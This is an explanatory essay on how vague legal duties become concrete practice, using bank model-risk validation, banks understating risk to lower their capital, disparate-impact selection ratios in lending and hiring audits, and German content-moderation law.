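The choice of interviewees could explain much of the difference. Bamberger and Mulligan selected privacy officers known for doing the job well, but an officer may honestly describe a policy that never reaches an engineer. Waldman's interviewees could say whether a policy had reached them, but they may never have heard of products that a privacy officer had stopped. Neither sample can show how common either pattern is across companies.

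Enforcement may explain some of the rest. A vague duty gives influence to whoever interprets it, but a privacy officer can use that influence to demand changes only if managers believe a regulator might reject the cheapest interpretation. Otherwise, managers can accept a completed form as compliance. For example, a privacy officer might write a policy that refusing cookies must be as easy as accepting them. A designer whose manager tracks the consent rate can nominally follow the policy by adding a refusal button, but make it pale grey so that fewer users notice it.

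## Risk-management duties as validation of bank models

A privacy officer who cannot change a design can only hope that the designer follows the spirit of the policy. US bank supervisors wanted stronger checks on the models that banks use to approve loans, value investments and estimate losses. They wanted banks to have each model reviewed by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get it changed.

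Supervisors can act against "unsafe or unsound practices", but the legal duty is too vague to specify how thoroughly a bank must check a credit model. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled that gap with joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both documents deal with model risk, the danger that a bank will make bad decisions because a model is wrong or because someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose.

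### One credit model through the routine

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets builds a model to estimate the probability that a car-loan applicant will default within a year. The bank approves applicants whose estimate is below 5% and expects to hold $4 billion of these loans.

The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a register of the models it is developing or using. Staff then judge the model's materiality, which depends on exposure (how much business relies on the output) and purpose. Because $4 billion of business relies on this model, it goes into the highest of the bank's three tiers and needs a full validation before launch. A model that predicts how many customers will visit a branch might go into the lowest tier, where staff only watch for changes that would make it more important. The bank decides how many tiers to use.

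Validators next assess conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, assumptions and data suit the model's purpose. They notice that the developers used loans from years of low unemployment, few of which ran for more than six years. The 2011 guidance warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times. The validators therefore ask for data from a recession, build a simple model for comparison, and recommend that the bank not use the new model for longer loans.

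Supervisors call this kind of criticism "effective challenge". In 2011 the Federal Reserve wrote that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the number of car loans has the wrong incentive. One who has never built a credit model may miss the problem with the data, and one the head of sales can overrule has no influence. At this bank, the risk committee accepts the recommendation, and engineers block the model from scoring loans longer than six years.

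After launch, the bank monitors the model for drift, a change in the applicants or in how the model behaves. Defaults take up to a year to appear, so banks often look first at whether the scores have shifted. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). For each band of scores, e is the share of applicants in the band when the developers built the model and a is the share now:

PSI = sum of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

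Suppose the low-, middle- and high-risk bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants during development, and now hold 35%, 30% and 35%. The low band contributes 0.053, the middle band nothing and the high band 0.084, so the index is about 0.14. By industry custom, banks investigate a value above 0.10 and treat one above 0.25 as a major shift. The bank has adopted both figures as triggers, so the monitoring team reports a breach of the lower one.

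The team finds that the bank has started taking applications from an online dealer whose customers have weaker credit. The model may still have estimated the new customers' risk correctly, so the bank keeps using it but checks it monthly instead of quarterly.

A year later, the bank can compare the model's predictions with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. One form, the back-test, uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. The model predicted that 200 of 10,000 new loans (2%) would default, but 260 did. If defaults were independent, chance alone would usually keep the number between about 173 and 227. They are not fully independent, since a factory closure can affect many borrowers at once. But the bank had already decided to act if defaults exceeded the prediction by more than 20%, and they exceeded it by 30%, so the model has failed.

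The bank can adjust the output, recalibrate the model, rebuild it or restrict its use. Rebuilding will take months, so the risk committee multiplies every estimate by 1.3 in the meantime. This raises one applicant's estimate from 4% to 5.2%, and the bank now refuses the application. A general duty to manage risk has thus changed the decision about a particular person. Separate fair-lending tests examine whether such refusals fall unfairly on some groups.

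If the bank had set its trigger at 35% instead of 20%, the same 260 defaults would have changed nothing and the applicant would have got the loan. Neither version of the guidance sets the trigger.

### What changed in April 2026

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
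| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only "complex" methods, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Validators | Generally staff with no stake in the result | Rigour matters more than the organisation chart |
| Results outside the bank's thresholds | Changes are "warranted" | Changes "may be warranted" |
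| Failure to follow the guidance | The letter refers to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism |

The new guidance also allows a bank to use a model before validating it if there is an urgent business need, as long as the bank pays more attention to the model's limits and adds suitable controls, such as a cap on its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's handbook for examiners on model risk and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

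A footnote qualifies the statement that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) includes a similar qualification, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The statement also partly repeats rules the agencies adopted in 2021, under which examiners do not criticise a bank for violating guidance.

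Still, the change probably weakens validators inside banks. Under SR 11-7, a validator could tell a reluctant manager that skipping the annual review would fall short of what supervisors expected. Now the validator has to argue that skipping it would be unsafe, which is harder to show before anything has gone wrong. But the change also lets a bank stop spending money on yearly reviews of stable models that hardly matter. The bank could reassign those validators to its credit models, but is not required to.

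### Generative AI and the "super intelligence" framework

SR 26-2 covers conventional statistical models and AI that is neither generative (producing text or images) nor agentic (taking actions). The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because they considered both too new and fast-changing. Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems.

The car-loan routine would be hard to apply to a chatbot. It compares one number with one later event, but a chatbot's answer to a customer has no such event to check it against. The supplier may also update the underlying model after the bank has validated it.

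The agencies said in April that they would "in the near future" issue a request for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems. Such a request collects views and creates no rules, as The Daily Record (2026) noted in June. The consultancy note *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (CRA, 2026) still described the request as planned on 9 July, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

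On 4 November the OCC (2026) instead published a framework for its own examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence", the term it now uses for artificial intelligence following an executive order. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, and examiners should apply them according to what would happen if a system failed rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Under SR 26-2, by contrast, a program that follows fixed rules may not count as a model.

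Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the OCC's framework suggests adapting validation to systems that give varying answers or change continuously. Banks may set monitoring thresholds according to a system's autonomy and the harm it could do, and may track rare but serious failures as well as average performance. The framework gives no figures and creates no new expectations for banks.

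State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for inspecting AI in September. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on federal supervisors to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue criticism of any kind, because these could hinder oversight of AI risks.

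### A back-test with a fixed number

Supervisors have sometimes set the threshold themselves. In 1996 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they needed to cover trading losses, but it set the test those models had to pass. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose money.

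The models estimate value-at-risk (VaR). If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Each day with a larger loss is an exception. Over 250 trading days, roughly a year, an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions. The Committee sorted the exception counts into three zones and assigned each a multiplier. In the basic calculation, required capital is the multiplier times the bank's average ten-day VaR.

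| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if losses exceed VaR on 1% of days | Chance if they exceed it on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | Under 0.1% | 3.0% |

The last two columns follow from the binomial distribution, assuming that exceptions on different days are independent. They show why the Committee included a yellow zone. About one in nine accurate models has five or more exceptions by chance, while a model that allows twice as many exceptions as it should stays in the green zone 44% of the time. A bank whose model falls in the yellow zone can therefore try to persuade its supervisor that the model is sound, whereas the supervisor generally presumes that a model in the red zone is unsound.

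An examiner with the daily results can check this test by counting exceptions, and a bank can't move the threshold after a bad year. But the test doesn't reflect the size of a loss, so a loss of $11 million and a loss of $1 billion each count as one exception.

The penalty is also limited. Suppose a bank's true ten-day VaR averages $100 million. If the bank reports this figure and stays in the green zone, it needs 3 × $100 million = $300 million of capital. If it reports half the true figure, it will probably have many exceptions, but even with the red-zone multiplier of 4 it needs only 4 × $50 million = $200 million. So the main deterrent is that the supervisor might make the bank change its model.

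### When the estimate sets the bank's own capital

The bank with the car-loan model has a commercial reason to want accurate estimates, because it loses money if it approves too many people who default. But if a model also determines how much capital the bank must have, the bank has a reason to underestimate risk. Capital from shareholders usually costs a bank more than borrowed money, so a lower risk estimate cuts its costs even if the risk is unchanged.

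Under the Basel I agreement of 1988, supervisors put loans into broad categories with fixed risk weights, and banks needed capital worth 8% of the weighted amount. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so it required €8 of capital for every €100 lent. The Basel II agreement allowed approved banks to calculate the weight from their own estimates, including the probability that the borrower would default within a year. A bank could therefore reduce the capital it needed by reporting a lower probability.

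*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examines what happened after Germany introduced this option in 2007, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 large ones adopted the model-based approach, and these had about 66,000 lending relationships in 2008. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time. For several years, a bank's capital requirements therefore depended on its own estimates for some loans but not others, although it estimated default probabilities for both.

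Two banks lending to the same company in the same year were estimating the same probability of default, so their estimates should have been similar whichever rules applied to the loan. But when the estimate affected required capital, it was 22% to 29% lower than when it didn't. For a typical loan, that reduced required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

The estimates also proved too low, with more of the loans under the model-based rules defaulting in each year from 2008 to 2012 than the banks had predicted. A recession could explain some of this, but the same banks' predictions for their other loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. It is also unlikely that supervisors had approved the worst models first, because the approved models were better at distinguishing companies that would default from those that would not, which a model can do even when all its probabilities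 are too low.

The gap between predicted and actual defaults was widest for the borrowers banks rated safest, where a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital the most. Among loans with the lowest estimates, banks predicted that 0.06% would default, but 0.53% did. They held €1.90 of capital for every €100 of unsecured lending in this group, and would have needed €6.10 if they had used the actual default rate. Across all the model-based loans in the sample, Behn and colleagues estimated the shortfall at €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital required at the time. Banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities for the same company than banks with more capital did.

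Interest rates suggest that the banks knew more about the risk than they reported. They charged an average of 8.8% on the model-based loans and 7.9% on the others. A bank that thought its model-based borrowers were safer would have had little reason to charge them more, so an honest mistake is less likely. However, the rates come from a smaller sample, and Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayments.

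Behn and colleagues trace the underestimated defaults mainly to new loans and do not accuse the banks of fraud. Estimates for existing loans did not suddenly fall when a portfolio moved to the new rules. Supervisors would have noticed a sudden drop. In 2010, banks underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. Most of the input to these models comes from companies' accounts, but staff can also include judgements, for example about a company's management. One possible explanation is that staff left out bad news they had no duty to record.

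German banks already had to validate these models every year and correct them if the estimates did not match actual defaults. The gap still lasted until the data ended in 2012. Annual validation may be better at catching a badly built model than at catching many small judgements that all lean the same way.

### Evidence from shared loans and trading desks

Plosser and Santos found results similar to the German ones in *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, a 2014 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on syndicated loans, in which several banks share a loan to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan, and the pattern remained when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself at different times. Across whole portfolios, the estimated probability of default differed by as much as one percentage point. A bank at the low end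 could raise a typical portfolio's ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets by up to 33%, for example from 9% to 12%.

This design shows that banks disagreed but doesn't identify which of them was right. Honest disagreement, however, should not depend on how much capital a bank has. Plosser and Santos's later version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, also reports that low-capital banks' estimates explained less of the variation in loan prices. The link between capital and the estimates was strongest for large, risky and opaque loans, where it would be hardest for an outsider to prove an estimate wrong.

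Trading models provide a more direct check, because a bank's daily losses soon show whether its VaR was too low. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined the quarterly VaR exceptions of large banks. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate 99% model should produce about 0.6 exceptions. When a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more exceptions in the following quarter. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading operations and when the financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures. Banks short of capital might have had more exceptions because markets were more volatile, so the paper used jumps in the Basel penalty to separate the incentive to underreport from other causes, and the result held.

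The best-known example of a model change that made a position look safer comes from JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012, credit derivatives held by its Chief Investment Office in London were pushing the office's VaR above its limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit, then approved a new VaR model at the end of the month. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report, the new model cut the office's VaR for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. The traders then enlarged their positions, which lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

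The bank's own investigation found that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10 / 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would have given 10 / 210, or 4.8%. The error made prices appear about half as volatile as they were. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

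SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months, and JPMorgan had an internal group that reviewed models. That group approved the new model after limited back-testing and let the office use it before the improvements the group had asked for were complete. The office needed a lower VaR quickly, and the reviewers had little time to question why it had fallen so far. The error may have been accidental, but one that doubled the VaR would probably have attracted more attention, because the traders would have had a reason to look for it.

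SR 26-2 describes models that help meet regulatory requirements as generally riskier than others. This is sensible given the evidence, because a bank has more reason to accept an error in its favour when the model's output determines its limits or capital. But the guidance also accepts urgent business need as a reason to use a model early, and JPMorgan's traders could have claimed such a need.

### The case for internal models and the limits on them

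The fixed weights that internal models replaced also distorted bank lending. If every company loan needs €8 of capital per €100, a bank has a reason to lend to the riskiest company in the category, which pays the most interest. An accurate model would remove that incentive by requiring less capital for safer loans. There is some evidence that this worked. German banks using the model-based approach increased their lending by about 9% compared with other banks. The increase was largest for borrowers with low estimated risk, but these were also the borrowers whose risk the banks underestimated most. Behn and colleagues did not try to calculate whether the additional lending was worth the loss of capital.

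Banks also need models to run their business, whatever the capital rules, and a supervisor who asks for the results can learn from them. So the studies may support checking the models more strictly rather than abandoning them. Independent checks can find more problems than a bank's own checks do. After the European Central Bank reviewed 25 German banks in 2013, the banks had to increase their provisions for losses on company loans by about €3 billion.

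Regulators kept internal models but limited how much banks could gain from them. Under the Basel III revisions that the Committee agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. The Committee also raised the lowest default probability that a bank can use for a company from 0.03% to 0.05%, and stopped banks from using their own estimates of how much they would lose if a large company defaulted.

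The German figures suggest that the 72.5% floor matters more than the 0.05% minimum. Banks predicted an average default rate of 0.06% for their safest loans, so the minimum would have changed few of the estimates by much. With a standard weight of 100%, the floor would require at least 0.725 × €8 = €5.80 of capital for every €100 lent, close to the €6.10 that actual defaults implied and far above the €1.90 that banks held. But the floor applies to a bank's total, so a bank with enough high-weighted loans elsewhere could still hold very little capital against its safest ones.

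Once a bank reaches the floor, lowering its risk estimates further doesn't reduce the capital it must hold, so it has no reason to understate them. It also has less reason to lend to safer companies, because two borrowers with the same standard risk weight then add the same amount to its minimum capital requirement.

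## Non-discrimination duties as selection ratios

US anti-discrimination laws contain no number like the 72.5% that the Basel Committee used to limit what banks gained from their own estimates. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and ECOA, the law that also requires reasons for refusing credit, places a similar ban on lenders. An employer that rejects women because they are women commits disparate treatment. Since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, employers can also be liable for disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking requirement that excludes one group more than another without a good business reason. Anyone who checks a CV-sorting program for disparate impact therefore has to decide how large a difference between groups to allow.

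In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), offered a figure in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The employer works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who get through, and compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

selection-rate ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

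Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies would generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This was a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at, and it never bound the courts. Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on only a few applicants.

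### Passing at 0.82 and failing by chance

Suppose a large and a small employer use the same CV-sorting program.

| | Large employer | Small employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men forwarded | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Women forwarded | 2,050 of 5,000 (41%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Four-fifths rule | Pass | Fail |
| Gap in standard deviations | 9.0 | 1.0 |

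The last row comes from the test that statisticians normally use for two rates. With m and w for the men's and women's rates, p for the rate among all applicants, and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of men and women, the gap in standard deviations is:

z = (m − w) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard deviations only about one time in twenty, so analysts usually call anything above two significant. Chance cannot plausibly explain the large employer's gap of nine. That employer passes the four-fifths rule, even though 450 more women would have gone through if the program had forwarded them at the men's rate. The small employer fails, but it would have passed if the program had forwarded one more woman. A program that ignored sex and forwarded a random 20 of the 40 applicants would break the rule about 34% of the time.

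The significance test has the opposite weakness. With a million men and a million women, rates of 50% and 49.8% differ by almost three standard deviations, although hardly anybody would care about the gap. Courts disagree about what to do in such cases. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) cites a 2014 ruling against Boston in which a federal appeals court held that claimants need not show a gap of practical importance. That case concerned a drug test that nearly all police officers of both races had passed, so the ratio was close to 1. Another appeals court had rejected a claim in 1991 because the gap, though statistically significant, was too small to matter.

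Even after a claimant proves a gap, the company can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would also serve that need.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

This last step gives lenders a reason to look for such an alternative before somebody else finds it. The lender trains hundreds of versions of its credit model, leaving out different combinations of inputs and changing the training settings. It calculates the prediction error and the selection-rate ratio for each version, then plots one against the other. It can discard any version that another beats on both measures. The remaining versions form a curve along which a better ratio comes with a larger error.

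Suppose the current model has a selection ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. Leaving out the applicant's college raises it to 0.88 and barely affects the predictions, because income carries most of the same information. Leaving out income as well raises the ratio to 0.93 but makes the predictions much worse. The lender has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a higher ratio.

The test in Regulation B's commentary used to be whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact, but no agency or court has said how much accuracy a lender must give up. Some lenders set their own limit, for example by rejecting any alternative that lowers a standard accuracy measure by more than 5%. Relman Colfax suggests lenders can base this limit on their ordinary model validation. A bank that would keep using a model after a 5% drop can't easily argue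 that the same drop is unacceptable when it would get more Black applicants approved.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart runs a platform that scores applicants for consumer loans on behalf of banks and investors. Its machine-learning model uses data about applicants' education as well as their credit. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could disadvantage communities of color. The three parties appointed Relman Colfax, a law firm, to test the model independently and publish its findings, a kind of review that few lenders have allowed.

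Relman Colfax looked for gaps of more than two standard deviations combined with a ratio below 0.90, a stricter threshold than four-fifths. In the latest data, Black, Hispanic and female applicants all had lower approval rates, but only the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90. The firm often finds such gaps in credit models, so it treated this one as a reason to search for alternatives and not as proof of a violation. The search focused on two candidates.

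| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, with every tested group at 0.90 or above |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The exact ratios and the scale of the error points are confidential. The profit figures assume that Upstart's existing model predicted every risk correctly, but it predicted too many defaults. Nobody knows whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

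To decide whether 4.8 points mattered, the firm measured how much the existing model's error varied. It divided the loans into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, so a repeat of the exercise would land within 10 points of the average about 68% of the time. The firm reasoned that Upstart had accepted performance anywhere in that range when it adopted the model, which made Model 2's performance acceptable but not Model 4's.

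Upstart instead compares two models directly on the same parts of the data. Suppose its model has errors of 480, 500, 520, 490 and 510 on five parts, and an alternative has errors of 484, 505, 526, 495 and 515. The averages are 500 and 505. The difference is less than the first average's standard error of about 7, so the alternative passes the firm's test. But the alternative did worse on all five parts, so the direct comparison shows that it is less accurate. Both calculations are correct. The results differ because Upstart was testing whether the alternative is worse at all, while the firm was testing whether it is worse by more than the lender already tolerates.

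The firm's question seems closer to the legal one, and it had some evidence that small differences fade once a model is in use. In an experiment with older loans, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on data from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the experiment used a simplified model, and the inputs were chosen partly using later data. The 10-point limit is also somewhat arbitrary. With 15 tests instead of five, it would shrink to about 5 points, even though a given error would cost the business just as much. Model 2 passes under either limit, but comes close to the 5-point one.

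According to Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitorship ended without the parties agreeing on a standard for judging future alternative models. Upstart argued that its investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt any alternative, because its developers have tuned the existing model for accuracy. A joint statement that Upstart published describes the dispute as one over Model 2, the alternative Relman Colfax proposed, but Upstart had already replaced the model under test, so there was nothing for Model 2 to replace.

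Upstart accepted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger. Because of the cost, it planned to use its newest method of searching for fairer models only when a ratio fell below 0.80, a figure that agencies set for hiring in 1978.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law sets no pass mark for the audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that the auditor must report the selection-rate ratio by race and sex, but that the law does not require anyone to act on a disparity.

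For tools that produce scores, the city's rules define the selection rate as the share of a group scoring above the median. Few employers forward half their applicants, so this measure can make a tool's results look more equal than they are in practice. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves of the same width, and women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. But if the employer forwards only the top tenth, it takes 12.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women, and the ratio is 0.64. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

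Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024) reports that students who checked the websites of 391 employers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. This does not show that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside the CV can decide that the law does not apply, and outsiders can't check that decision. Employers with embarrassing ratios have the most reason to decide this, and *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that penalties start at $500.

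The city has done little to test these decisions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible department. The department had received two complaints in two years, and its review of 32 companies had found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### What vendors and employers can each measure

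Even a willing employer may struggle to audit its hiring, because it often assembles the process from several companies' products. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews the literature and the laws on such arrangements. It contains no measurements of its own, but explains how every participant can believe it complies while the combined system discriminates.

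Suppose a vendor's ranking tool has a selection ratio of 0.90 for women. The employer then applies its own filter for gaps in employment to the applicants who pass the ranking, with a ratio of 0.88. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.79, which fails. Neither the vendor nor the employer can inspect how the other screens applicants.

Local Law 144 puts every duty on the employer and none on the vendor, which can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi also point out that job platforms hold applicant data that an audit may need but have no duty to share it. They conclude that nobody can see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. That conclusion may be too strong for the selection ratio, because an employer that records applicants' sex and race can compare those who applied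 with those it interviewed without knowing how any tool works. It would learn that the process has a ratio of 0.79, but might not be able to tell which product to change.

### Federal rules in December 2026

The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, rules and enforcement.

In lending, the CFPB published a final rule on 22 April 2026 that deleted disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The regulation had included it since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* quotes the CFPB's new view that ECOA's wording "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The change made little difference to the CFPB's own work because the agency had already stopped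 using the doctrine in supervision and enforcement, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. The Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned the doctrine, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a challenge on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). Home loans remain subject to disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) predicts the largest effect on credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Personal loans are Upstart's main business. State laws also still apply, although mortgage lenders have sued to block New Jersey's new rule.

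In employment, the Justice Department concluded on 9 June 2026 that the 1978 Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged decisions based on race. The federal personnel agency, OPM, then removed them from its own regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind them too, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027.

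These changes don't repeal disparate impact in employment, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* says OPM's change will have limited practical impact on private employers. A less noticed EEOC proposal could matter more. According to Constangy's *The Big Ten*, the agency also wants to end the record-keeping duties attached to the Guidelines, and an employer that stops recording applicants' race and sex can't calculate a selection ratio.

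### What a fixed ratio gains and loses

The ratio's main advantage is that anyone with four counts can calculate it in a minute. An employer can use it to compare two vendors without seeing their code, and a regulator can use it to compare a thousand employers. The Upstart tests, by contrast, needed lawyers, statisticians and access to confidential data, so a small employer could not afford them.

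But the ratio doesn't measure whether a program selects the right people. If a program selected the best men and the same proportion of women at random, its ratio would be a perfect 1. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal the problem. The ratio also leaves out people who never applied, so a lender can improve its figures by advertising where few Black customers will see the offer.

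A company can also raise the ratio without making its model fairer. In the bell-curve example, forwarding the top 90% of applicants instead of the top 10% raises the ratio from 0.64 to 0.95. This leaves most of the selection to recruiters, who may not measure their own ratio.

Mortgage lenders raise a different objection in their case against New Jersey. They say the state's rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. A lender under pressure to reach a target might be tempted to set a lower cut-off for one group, which would be disparate treatment. But it can instead drop an input that adds little accuracy and apply the new model to everyone in the same way, as the Upstart search did. The objection is stronger against a ratio that every company must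 reach than against one that only starts an investigation.

Upstart's protocol uses the ratio in that second way. If the ratio falls below 0.90, the company must search for an alternative model, but it may keep its current one if it finds nothing suitable. A false alarm therefore uses some computing and staff time. If the large employer in the first example treated 0.80 as a pass mark, it would stop at 0.82 and not investigate the shortfall of 450 women.

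## Content-moderation law as removal decisions

An employer that stops at a ratio of 0.82 saves the money an investigation would require, while any mistake harms the rejected women. Content-moderation law creates a similar imbalance. A platform may be fined for leaving an unlawful post online, but if it deletes a lawful one, most of the loss falls on the author and the people who would have read it.

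Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, is an unusually clear example of this division. From January 2018 it required social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint, and other unlawful content usually within seven days. Systematic failures could lead to fines of up to €50 million. The law listed 22 existing offences, such as insult, incitement to hatred and the use of banned symbols, and created no new ones. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has since largely replaced it.

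"Manifestly" is vague. Heldt (2019) points out in *Reading between the lines and the numbers* that the law's official explanation defines content as manifestly unlawful if establishing its unlawfulness requires no "in-depth examination", but does not specify when an examination becomes in-depth.

### From a criminal offence to a deleted comment

Suppose a user comments under a news video that people should set fire to the local refugee hostel, and another user reports it. The comment may be a public call to commit a crime, which is one of the 22 offences, or a sarcastic imitation of people who say such things. The platform's lawyers have to turn the offence into advice that a reviewer can apply within a day. They might advise reviewers to treat a call for violence as manifestly unlawful if it names a target and nothing around it suggests irony or quotation.

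The reviewer may never need this advice, because the platform's house rules probably ban calls for violence whether or not they are crimes. Heldt found that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter checked complaints against their house rules first. A platform can delete a post worldwide for breaking its house rules, but if a post is unlawful only in Germany, the platform might block it just for users there. House rules also take less work to apply than criminal law.

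Google's report on YouTube for the second half of 2022, *Entfernungen von Inhalten nach dem Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, describes the rest of the process. Google grouped the 22 offences into seven categories, such as "violence" and "privacy", because few people who complain know the criminal code. Reviewers worked in two shifts every day of the year. They followed detailed internal instructions, parts of which YouTube keeps secret so that users can't exploit them. The instructions include exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material.

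A reviewer who was unsure passed the case to a senior reviewer, who could pass it to YouTube's lawyers. The lawyers could consult Google's German legal department, which could hire a criminal law firm. A separate team rechecked about 30% of each week's decisions. Weekly meetings with the lawyers led to changes in the instructions.

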